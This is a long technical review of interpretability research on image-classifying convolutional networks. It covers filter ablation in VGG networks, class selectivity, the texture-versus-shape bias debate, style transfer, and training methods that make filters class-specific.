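The pruning results also show that overall accuracy can hide losses in individual classes. Removing 102 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer reduced overall accuracy only from 57% to 54%, but about half of the 1,000 classes lost more than 3 points.

How much a class depends on single filters also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues found that after they added batch normalisation to AlexNet, removing one filter did less damage to the class it affected most. Randomly switching off whole filters in the last convolutional layer during training reduced this damage much more, although the damage then rose in the layer before. The two common versions of the ImageNet VGG-16 may therefore also differ in how much their classes depend on single filters.

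### VGG-16 and the ski resort

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper in the dispute to test VGG-16. It used a version of the network that was trained on Places365 and identifies the correct scene in 53.3% of validation images. Before removing any filters, Bau and colleagues labelled them with a revised form of Network Dissection. In this version, a program outlined the objects instead of people, and the strongest 1% of each filter's activations were kept instead of the strongest 0.5%.

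These are the numbers of distinct concepts they found in two layers of the fifth block:

| Kind of concept | conv5_1 | conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Parts of objects | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

Of all 13 convolutional layers, conv5_3 had detectors for the most objects and conv5_1 for the most parts. This fits the idea that VGG-16 assembles objects from parts near the top of the network. But the counts depend on the outlining program, whose outlines of objects reach a mean IoU of only 23.4% against the correct ones. The list of parts also includes the top, bottom, left and right half of every object, which people would not normally call parts.

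The network had learned these objects without labels for them. For example, filter 150 of conv5_3 responds to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes where aeroplanes might appear, such as "runway" and "hangar". (It is unrelated to filter 150 of the ImageNet VGG-16, which FilTag tagged "cannon".) Bau and colleagues used a threshold on the filter's highest activation to separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other 998. Its balanced accuracy was 85.6%, which is the mean of the share of aeroplane images it found and the share of other images it rejected.

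Although that figure looks better than the precision scores Gale and colleagues reported for bus filters in the same kind of network, about 99% of the images above the threshold could still show something other than an aeroplane. Aeroplanes are about as rare in ImageNet as the monarch butterflies in their AlexNet test, where the same problem arose.

To find out which filters the network relies on to recognise each scene, Bau and colleagues removed the 512 filters of conv5_3 one at a time. They ranked the filters by how much each removal lowered accuracy for that scene on training images, then removed the top-ranked filters together and tested the network on validation images. Testing on separate images helps show whether those filters matter in general or only seemed important by chance.

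For "ski resort", the four most important filters respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The middle column shows balanced accuracy at separating ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. The last column shows ordinary accuracy over all 365 scenes, where guessing gives 0.27%.

| Filters in conv5_3 | Ski resort against the rest | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
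| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes showed the same pattern. Without its 20 most important filters, a scene's balanced accuracy averaged 53.0%, barely above guessing. With only those 20 filters, it averaged just 3.6 points lower than in the complete network.

The middle column cannot be compared directly with the losses Zhou and colleagues reported, because half of the score comes from rejecting other scenes. If the network rejects nearly all other scenes, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of the ski resorts. On the same assumption, it recognises about 28% after losing four filters and 7% after losing 20. A loss of 17.4 points in the table would then be about 35 points in the measure used for the bed filter.

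This is strong evidence that the scene-trained VGG-16 needs a small group of filters for each scene, but the evidence that 20 filters are enough is weaker. If the reduced network recognised 95% of the ski resorts but also mistook 40% of all other photographs for ski resorts, its balanced accuracy would be 77.5%, almost the same as in the table. Bau and colleagues' score does not separate missed ski resorts from other photographs mistaken for them, and an overall accuracy of 2.1% shows that the reduced network misclassifies nearly everything else. The 20 filters also receive their input from all the filters in the earlier layers, which Bau and colleagues left intact.

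The important filters are also shared between scenes. Listing the 20 most important filters for each of 365 scenes gives 7,300 entries, but there are only 512 filters, so the average filter is among the 20 most important for about 14 scenes. The ski resort results are consistent with this. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and a complete failure to recognise ski resorts would account for less than 0.3 of that, so accuracy on other scenes must have fallen too.

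Bau and colleagues also found that filters important to many scenes matched named concepts best, while those important to one scene or none matched worst. A snow filter, for example, presumably helps the network recognize ski slopes and glaciers as well as ski resorts. If this holds generally, a search for filters with clear names will mostly find ones that several classes share, and a filter important to only one class may have no obvious name.

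Further evidence came from altering images instead of filters. In one example, the network classified a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom after changes too small for a person to notice. The responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree filters fell, and filters for beds, heads and sofas responded where there were none. Across 1,000 altered images, the filters whose responses changed most were those that ablation had shown to be important for the original class or the new one. This suggests that the network also uses these filters when none have been removed.

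### Damage and recovery in VGG-19

For ImageNet, the closest evidence comes from *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which examines VGG-19 with batch normalisation. The researchers removed larger groups of filters, up to a quarter of a layer at a time. They built each group from one filter and those with the most similar weights, starting once from every filter in the layer.

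Layers 33 and 46 mattered much more than the others. The numbers appear to count every step of the network from zero, including batch normalisation, ReLUs and pooling. If so, these layers are conv4_3 and conv5_3, and the last convolutional layer, conv5_4, is number 49. Removing filters from that last layer did comparatively little damage. Conv5_3 is the last convolutional layer in VGG-16, but VGG-19 has one more after it, so findings about conv5_3 in one network may not apply to the other.

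Different classes depended on different layers. Removing 10% of the filters in layer 7 or 20 reduced accuracy on one class more than on most others, but removing filters from layer 33 reduced it less than on most. Accuracy on some classes rose, mainly after small removals from layers that had little effect overall. Each class has only 50 validation images, so a single image changes its accuracy by 2 percentage points, and some of this variation may be chance. The experiment cannot show whether a class depended on one of the removed filters or on all of them.

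Meyes and colleagues then retrained the damaged network, leaving the layers before the damage unchanged. After they removed a quarter of the filters in layer 33 or 46, a single pass through the training images restored top-5 accuracy to within 1 point of the original. They repeated the cycle of removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy was still less than 4 points below the original. The rest of the network evidently relied on the missing filters, but retraining could compensate for the loss of most of them.

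They also removed hidden outputs from a small digit network, one at a time and in pairs. Removing some pairs did more damage than the combined damage from removing each output alone. This can happen when either output can compensate for the loss of the other. Ablating a single filter can therefore underestimate the importance of what it detects.

### Training networks without selective filters

Leavitt and Morcos raised a more basic objection to ablation. It removes a filter from a network that has learned to use it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a filter in the first place. They therefore controlled selectivity during training. Instead of reducing the classification error alone, they reduced a combined quantity:

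classification error − α · mean class selectivity index

The mean covers all convolutional layers and weights each one equally. A negative α penalizes selective filters, while a positive α rewards them. The size of α sets how much weight selectivity has relative to accuracy.

They trained three kinds of network, each 20 times per setting. The first was similar to VGG-16, but with batch normalisation and a single fully connected layer of 512 outputs in place of the two with 4,096. They trained this network and ResNet-20, a small residual network, to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained the third, ResNet-18, to recognise the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller ImageNet images.

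| Network and data | Mean selectivity after ordinary training | Reduced to about | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5% |
| VGG-16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | −1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.09 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | none |

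A filter with an index of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its best class as to the other classes on average, and one with an index of 0.22 about 1.6 times as strongly. At 0.03, the response is only about 6% stronger. The VGG-like network was thus almost as accurate with filters that hardly favoured any class.

On CIFAR-10, the VGG-like network was naturally more selective than ResNet-20. The two networks differ in both width and skip connections, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible. The VGG-like network and ResNet-18 had equal selectivity index values, but this means little because the index depends on the number of classes.

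Making filters more selective hurt all three networks. The VGG-like network lost accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and ResNet-18's accuracy fell from about 52% to about 25% at a strong setting. In ResNet-20, many filters stopped responding altogether. Leavitt and Morcos changed the ReLU to prevent this, but accuracy still dropped sharply.

A network might avoid the penalty by spreading its class information over several filters. Suppose one filter responds to beds and sofas, a second to beds and tables, and a third to sofas and tables. No filter is specific to beds, but the next layer can recover the exact response of a bed filter by adding the first two responses, subtracting the third and halving the result.

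To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched the two ResNets for the rotation of each layer's filters that gave the highest selectivity. Averaged over the network, this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the training had not simply hidden the selectivity in mixtures of filters. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same at every penalty strength, perhaps because those layers are so close to the class scores. Networks may need some class-specific signals near the output, even if no single filter carries them.

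These results are consistent with the ablations on AlexNet and VGG-16. When a network develops a bed filter, its later layers develop weights that use it, and removing the filter leaves those weights without their input. A network that never develops such a filter learns to recognise bedrooms from other combinations of filters. A trained network can therefore depend on class-specific filters that the task doesn't require. The recovery of VGG-19 is an intermediate case, since its later layers first depended on certain filters and then adapted to their loss.

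The results for the VGG-like network may still understate how much it needs selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos report only overall accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues had shown can hide large losses in individual classes. On CIFAR-10, an overall loss of 1 point could mean that one class lost 10. With 1,000 classes instead of ten, the ImageNet VGG-16 may also be less able to replace selective filters with combinations of unselective ones.

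### Selective filters early in training

If networks can do without selective filters, it is unclear why ordinary training produces them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated this by tracking selectivity in ResNet-50 over 90 passes through the ImageNet training set. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's main groups of layers during the first pass. It then fell quickly over the next few passes in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

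The team removed filters at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups, this did more damage early in training than later. But in all of the first three groups, removing filters in random order did even more damage throughout training. The selective filters mattered more than random ones only in the last group, where this held throughout training. This helps explain why the earlier studies disagreed, since Morcos and colleagues found their negative correlation mostly in early layers, while many of the clearest class-specific effects in Zhou's and Bau's work come from the last convolutional layer.

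Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the first three groups. Accuracy stayed clearly lower throughout training when the penalty applied from the start, but the network did almost as well as an ordinary one when the penalty began after the first pass or later. If they lifted an early penalty after a few passes, the network recovered over 20 or more further passes. Rewarding selectivity in the early passes did not help.

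They conclude that the selective filters in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly left over from a stage when the network needed them. More speculatively, they suggest that late layers use rough class information from early layers as a shortcut during that stage, because the outputs of the two were unusually similar at first. In ResNet-50, skip connections could carry this information forward. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so the same stage may be weaker or absent there.

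## Texture and shape in the features of each class (from 2019)

Removing a filter that responds to dogs can show that a network uses it to recognise dogs, but not whether the filter detects a dog's outline, its ears or its fur. Images generated for VGG-16's upper layers don't show which it is either, because they mix textures with recognisable parts. A method for generating textures gave an early sign that texture might matter more than outline.

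### Texture as a Gram matrix

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the ImageNet VGG-19 to generate new images with the texture of a given photograph. They described a texture by how strongly pairs of filters in a layer respond at the same positions. If F_ik is the activation of filter i at position k, the Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of filters i and j:

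G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

Take a layer with two filters and four positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Filter 1 paired with itself gives 2² + 1² = 5, and filter 2 paired with itself gives 1² + 3² = 10. The two filters together give 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. The rows of the Gram matrix are therefore (5, 5) and (5, 10).

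If both activations at position 1 move to position 4, and both at position 3 move to position 2, the sums still contain the same terms, so the matrix stays the same. If only filter 2's activations move, the diagonal entries stay the same but the entry for the pair drops to 0, because the two patterns no longer occur together. The matrix therefore shows which patterns occur together and how strongly, but not where.

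To generate a texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the Gram matrices in several layers matched those of the original image. When they matched all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the results were almost indistinguishable from natural textures, though very regular patterns such as brick walls sometimes failed. When the original was an ordinary ImageNet photograph, small regions stayed intact but their arrangement was lost, so a wheel could be preserved without the rest of the car. The intact regions were larger when higher layers were included, because filters there have larger receptive fields.

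A yellow box in the corner of a source image reappeared near the same corner of the generated image, although Gram matrices store no positions. Gatys and colleagues traced this to feature maps, from conv3_1 upwards, that are active only along the borders of the image, probably because of the zeros that the network adds there. At least some of VGG-19's filters therefore detect the edge of the image and are unrelated to any class.

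They also trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of VGG-19's last pooling layer. Its top-5 accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for the full network, so the positions of features in the last layer add very little. But the receptive field of that layer is 268 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel image, so a single activation could still depend on the shape of a whole animal. The result therefore doesn't show that small patches of texture are enough to recognise objects.

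Better evidence comes from BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that Brendel and Bethge restricted to small receptive fields. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) report in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that BagNets reach a top-5 accuracy on ImageNet of 70.0% with fields of 9×9 pixels and 86.4% with 33×33, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore recognise many ImageNet classes without information about how the patches of an image fit together.

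### A cat with the skin of an elephant

To find out whether ordinary networks work this way, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which grew out of texture synthesis and adjusts an image until its activations in a chosen layer match those of one photograph and its Gram matrices match those of another. One image has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

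The source images were 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. All four networks in the study had classified every source image correctly. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 combined images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They excluded images whose shape and texture categories matched from the analysis.

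Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not favour shape or texture. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, received the same images, and Geirhos and colleagues converted their predictions from 1,000 classes to the 16 categories. If n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and n_texture the number that match the texture, then

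share of shape decisions = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

VGG-16 was the furthest from the human result. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 also favoured texture. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) used different images and again found a stronger texture bias in VGG-16 (76.00%) than in ResNet-50 (55.11%).

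This is a reason for caution about calling a conv5_3 filter a "dog detector". Dogs and dog fur nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs, so a filter for fur would have dogs in its top patches and a high class selectivity index for some breed, and removing it would make the network worse at recognizing dogs. None of these measurements can distinguish a fur filter from a dog filter. But the cue-conflict experiment measured only the networks' final answers. VGG-16 could have filters for the outlines of dogs that have little influence on the class scores. Finding them would require recording individual filters' responses to images like the elephant-skinned cat.

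The bias also depends on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images made 81% of its decisions by shape, up from 22% with the original photographs. AlexNet and VGG-16 shifted similarly when trained on them. The VGG-16 architecture can evidently support shape-based recognition, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to encourage it.

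### Part detectors in a texture-biased network

These results seem to contradict the older picture of VGG-16, in which filters for windows and wheels combine to detect a car. Geirhos and colleagues present the two views as rival hypotheses, but how much they conflict depends on what counts as texture.

In their study, a texture is any image region whose statistics are the same throughout, including a region filled with copies of one object. The "bottle texture" is a photograph of many bottles side by side, and a filter that detects bottles would respond all over it. If style transfer applies this texture to the outline of a bear, the filter may still respond to pieces of bottle, and the answer "bottle" counts as a texture decision. A network could therefore have excellent part detectors and still score as strongly texture-biased if it makes little use of how the parts are arranged.

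This reading fits an earlier finding by Mahendran and Vedaldi that VGG-16's second fully connected layer gives nearly the same output for a jumble of bird parts as for a whole bird. The cue-conflict result does undermine the further assumption that the upper layers detect whether wheels and windows form the outline of a car.

Texture may be more useful than shape for recognising dog breeds. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, with a version whose filters sample more widely spaced positions, which encourages the use of shape. After they retrained only the last layer for each task, the shape-biased version was 3.1 points better at recognising sketches and 26.5 points worse at recognising dog breeds. They attribute the loss to weaker use of texture. That explanation is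 incomplete, because the same network did as well as the ordinary one on a dataset consisting only of textures (46.8% against 46.6%). The wider spacing may have made the network miss some other kind of fine detail, such as the shape of a muzzle.

### Problems with the test images

The share of shape decisions leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% therefore gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%.

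This matters because networks often match neither the shape nor the texture in these images. Kim and colleagues found that, on average across many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, the top prediction among all 1,000 classes matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. When they allowed only the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape share of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, so the apparent strength of the bias depends heavily on which answers the experimenter allows.

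People have trouble with the images too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Part of the human preference for shape may therefore come from the textures being hard to identify. In a new set of images with clearer cues, the convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, a much smaller advantage for texture than with the original images.

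VGG-16 may also be at the bottom of the table partly because style transfer usually relies on the features of a VGG network, so the textures in the test were presumably tuned to filters much like its own. In a control without style transfer, Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouette of one object with a photograph of another's texture, and the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. They caution that these images separate shape and texture less cleanly, but the control leaves some doubt about the exact figure of 17.2%.

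### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the conclusion altogether. Their main objection is that a network's answer when two cues disagree doesn't show how much it needs either cue in an ordinary photograph. They also object that the textures in the cue-conflict images carry colour and pieces of outline, and cover the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class more space. The icons participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged participants towards shape.

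They therefore weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into squares and shuffled them, using a 3×3 grid for the overall outline and a 6×6 grid for local shape. For texture they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and for colour they converted the image to grey. The test set had 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images:

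| Information weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 60.6% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 91.0% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 96.1% |

Losing local shape did by far the most damage. A ResNet-50 depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions include corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have distinctive repeating patterns. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. When they trained ResNet-50 on satellite images instead, it depended much more on texture.

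Burgert and colleagues did not test a VGG, and the comparison between rows has two weaknesses. Shuffling leaves visible seams between the squares. In a control with an 8×8 grid, they drew the seams onto unshuffled photographs, and the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54% of its accuracy. With full shuffling it kept 7%, so the seams explain much of the loss, but not all of it. The two treatments also differ in strength. By the paper's measures, shuffling on the 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture.

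Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, built their reply on that second weakness. They measured how far each treatment blurs the boundaries between categories. For a set of hand-designed image features, let J be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

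If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the index is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with a wavy distortion, then compared treatments with similar index values. All five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under the blur than under the distortion, the opposite of Burgert's result.

Matching the damage is a clear improvement, but the new treatments are not equivalent to the old ones. A wavy distortion bends a wheel without cutting it apart, so it tests local shape much less severely than shuffling does. Gaussian blur also weakens edges, and in Jiang and colleagues' own checks it reduced two measures of shape to 79% and 57% of their original values. Hand-designed features may also miss information that a trained network uses. *The Shape of Events* (2026) treats cue conflict and suppression as complementary, which seems sensible while the results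 depend so much on the choice of treatment.

Much of this dispute is about where to draw the line between texture and local shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a row of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the contour of each bottle as local shape. The two studies are closer on overall shape than their titles suggest. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy on photographs cut into nine squares and shuffled, so it cannot have depended much on complete outlines. If the same holds for VGG-16, its "dog" and "car" filters most likely detect fur, faces, wheels and other pieces of an object, and depend little on its overall shape.

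### Why style transfer favoured VGG

VGG networks are also connected with texture through style transfer, which for years nearly always used their features, even after ResNets had become better classifiers. *CNN based texture synthesize with Semantic segment* (2016) found VGG-16 and VGG-19 about equally good at generating textures, and both much better than AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Gatys and colleagues had also got poorer textures, overlaid with a grid, from a close copy of AlexNet. VGG-19 is still used to generate textures, for example in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026).

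Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, looked for the cause by changing one part of the architecture at a time. ResNet-50 transferred colours but missed larger patterns such as brush strokes. Removing its skip connections greatly improved the results. They then made the network more like a VGG, with 3×3 filters and max-pooling, which helped a little more. Putting skip connections back into this version undid all the gains.

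In their explanation, the skip connections carry forward values that are never negative. If an activation is 5 and the next two blocks add 1 each, it grows to 7, and only a large negative value can bring it back down. In VGG-16 every layer computes new activations, so a large one is not carried directly into the next layer's output. Wang and colleagues measured the effect with normalised entropy, which is 1 when all activations are equal and close to 0 when one dominates. Entropy fell with depth in networks with skip connections and stayed high in those without.

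Peaks harm style transfer because it minimises squared differences between Gram matrices. If one entry is 100 and another is 10, and the generated image misses both by 10%, the squared errors are 100 and 1. The program therefore works almost entirely on reducing the first error, and the image reproduces a few dominant patterns but little of the rest of the style.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues passed the activations through a softmax before comparing them, which flattens the peaks. Trained ResNets could then do better than VGG-19 with the standard method. This supports their explanation, but they measured entropy in networks with random weights and used only ten style images, so trained filters may differ in detail.

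Studies disagree about the role of training. Wang and colleagues report that a VGG with random weights transfers style about as well as a trained one, whereas Gatys and colleagues found that texture synthesis failed with random weights. The difference in tasks may be enough to explain the disagreement, since style transfer usually starts from a photograph and texture synthesis from noise. But if random filters can transfer style about as well, VGG's success at style transfer is little evidence of what its trained filters detect. In the cue-conflict test, 77.9% of ResNet-50's decisions followed the texture, so its weakness at style transfer does not mean that it classifies by shape.

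## Filters that respond to several classes, and two remedies (from 2020)

A filter that detects fur or wheels will respond to every class that has them. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, called this filter-class entanglement: one filter serves several classes, and one class uses several filters. A table of made-up mean activations shows the pattern:

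| | Husky | Tabby | Sports car | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 (fur) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter 2 (wheels) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Filter 3 (grass) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Knowing that filter 2 was active does little to explain why the network labels a photograph "tractor", because sports cars activate it almost as strongly. Wheels and grass together point to a tractor. A reader can keep track of such combinations with three filters, but the 512 filters of conv5_3 form 130,816 pairs, and a class may depend on a much larger group.

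A wheel filter is easy to understand even though it responds to several classes, so Liang and colleagues probably go too far when they call entanglement one of the main reasons why convolutional networks are hard to interpret. Filters that respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic, are harder to explain. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found one in AlexNet that responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

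Some researchers have changed the training so that each filter specialises. Others leave the network as it is and interpret combinations of filters.

### Training filters to detect one part

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, added a term to the training error for each filter in the highest convolutional layers. This term, the filter loss, pushes the filter to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as the head of a cat, and not to images of other kinds of object. Training needs class labels but not part labels.

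The loss compares each feature map with a set of ideal maps, or templates. For a map of n×n positions there are n² positive templates, each with a peak at a different position, and one negative template for images without the part. The value of a positive template at position (i, j) is

t(i, j) = τ · max(1 − β · d/n, −1)

Here d is the number of horizontal plus vertical steps from (i, j) to the peak, τ is a small positive constant, and β is about 4. On a 14×14 map, the template is positive up to three steps from its peak and reaches its minimum of −τ at seven steps. The negative template is −τ everywhere.

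To see how well a feature map fits a template, the program multiplies the two position by position and adds up the products. A map with a single activation of 4 scores 4τ on the template that peaks there. If the map has another activation of 4 at least seven steps away, that position subtracts 4τ and the score falls to zero. The program turns these scores into probabilities p(x | μ) of the feature map x given the template μ, and the filter loss is

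Loss = −MI(X; Ω) = −Σ_μ p(μ) Σ_x p(x | μ) · log( p(x | μ) / p(x) )

MI is mutual information, X is the set of the filter's feature maps over the training images, and Ω is the set of templates. All templates have the same prior probability p(μ), which is 1/197 on a 14×14 map. The loss is low when each feature map clearly matches only one template. Zhang and colleagues prove that reducing the loss makes a filter's response more exclusive to one category and more concentrated in one place.

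The program assigns each filter to the category that activates it most on average. It also adds a mask after the layer. The mask multiplies the feature map by the template centred on the map's strongest activation, then sets negative values to zero. On a 14×14 map, at most 25 positions around the peak stay above zero. The mask always uses a positive template, even on images without the part, because the correct category of a new image is not available.

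### Results for VGG-16

To build the interpretable VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the top convolutional layer and added another layer of 512 interpretable filters above it. They started from pretrained convolutional weights and trained the network further on animal photographs. Most of their networks only had to distinguish one kind of animal from random images.

They used a score called location instability to measure whether a filter stays on the same part. For each photograph, they measured the distance from the filter's strongest activation to a landmark, such as the head, and divided it by the image's diagonal. Location instability is the standard deviation of these distances across the filter's top 100 images, averaged over landmarks and filters. A filter that always detects shoulders would score low because the distance from shoulder to head varies little.

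| Network | 30 kinds of animal | Six kinds of animal | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.137 |
| VGG-16 with an extra ordinary layer | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| Interpretable VGG-16 | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.076 |

The interpretable network was the most stable on all three datasets. But just adding an ordinary layer achieved between a third and two thirds of the improvement, so comparing only the first and last rows would exaggerate the effect of the method.

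The filter loss also contributed little to this improvement. On the six kinds of animal, a version with the mask but without the loss scored 0.094, marginally better than the full method's 0.096. In the first of the two interpretable layers, adding the loss to the mask did help, reducing instability from 0.134 to 0.126.

The effect on class specificity was clearer. In one VGG-16 trained with the filter loss to tell the six animals apart, a filter's highest activation averaged 948.9 on images of its own animal and 81.5 on the others, a ratio of about 12. Without the filter loss, the averages were 40.5 and 12.9, a ratio of about 3. In a second version, trained with a softmax, the filter loss raised the ratio from 11 to 21.

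Accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.6% for the VGG-16 that classified the six animals with a softmax, but fell from almost 99% to between about 95% and 97% for the networks that recognised a single kind of animal. Zhang and colleagues had expected a small loss from restricting the filters to object parts. They do not report the accuracy of the version with an extra ordinary layer, so the gain on six animals may come from the added layer rather than the more specialised filters.

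With 512 filters and six animals, each animal gets about 85 filters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that with many categories, each would get only a few filters and accuracy might suffer. ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, would be a much harder test. The method also assumes that each image contains one object and that categories do not share parts, so that a dog's eye looks different from a cat's. The second assumption would be hard to maintain for two similar breeds of dog.

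The method also does not suit textures, which the cue-conflict experiments suggest the ordinary VGG-16 relies on heavily. Filters trained to detect compact parts may therefore be easier to understand partly because they detect something different, so they are poor evidence about what the original filters do.

### Gates for each class

Liang and colleagues controlled only which classes each filter is used for, without requiring it to detect a part. They used a matrix G with a row for each class and a column for each filter, whose entries, called gates, are between 0 and 1. On some training steps, the program multiplies each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its gate in the row for the image's correct class. If the gates for "plane" are 1 for filter 1 and 0 for filter 2, and an image of a plane gives them mean activations of 4 and 3, the network has to recognise the plane from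 4 and 0.

The program learns the gates together with the network's weights by minimising

L = CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁ · CE(y, ŷ_G) + λ₂ · d(‖G‖₁, g)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error. It compares the correct class y with the ordinary prediction ŷ and with the gated prediction ŷ_G. The last term penalises the sum of all gates, ‖G‖₁, when it exceeds a limit g. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the added terms. Each filter's largest gate must be 1, so every filter belongs fully to at least one class, though similar classes can share a filter. Earlier methods fixed in advance which filters belonged to which class.

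Liang and colleagues found that alternating between predictions with and without the gates worked better than using both at every step, because the gates block most filters and so weaken the training signal. On CIFAR-10, they used the gates in one of every three passes through the training images. They removed the gates for testing because the gates depend on the correct class, which is not known for a new image.

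The gated passes alone would not make filters class-specific. The gates depend on the correct label, so a "plane" filter could respond to every image and still give perfect results, as long as it always raised the plane score. On an ordinary pass, the same filter would also raise the plane score for photographs of trucks, and training would correct it. Together, the two kinds of pass push the filter to respond only to planes.

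### Accuracy and the "plane" test

Liang and colleagues tested the gates mainly on ResNets and also on AlexNet, but not on a VGG. To measure class specificity, they calculated the mutual information between a filter's mean activation and whether an image belongs to a particular class. They took each filter's highest value over all classes, then averaged these values over the filters. Unlike Morcos and colleagues' version of mutual information, this score is calculated for one class at a time.

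| Network and data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with gates | Mutual-information score, ordinary | Mutual-information score, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.69% | 91.92% | 0.112 | 0.160 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 69.76% | 67.84% | 0.551 | 0.626 |

On CIFAR-10, the highest possible score is about 0.325 nats (the unit used by the paper's software), because one image in ten belongs to each class. The gates therefore raised the score from about a third of the maximum to about half, with no loss of accuracy.

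The ImageNet scores are harder to interpret. If one image in 1,000 belongs to a class, a filter's output can carry at most about 0.01 nats of information about membership, so scores above 0.5 are impossible under the paper's definition. Liang and colleagues may have sampled the images differently for this calculation. The scores still increase as expected, but the size of the increase means little.

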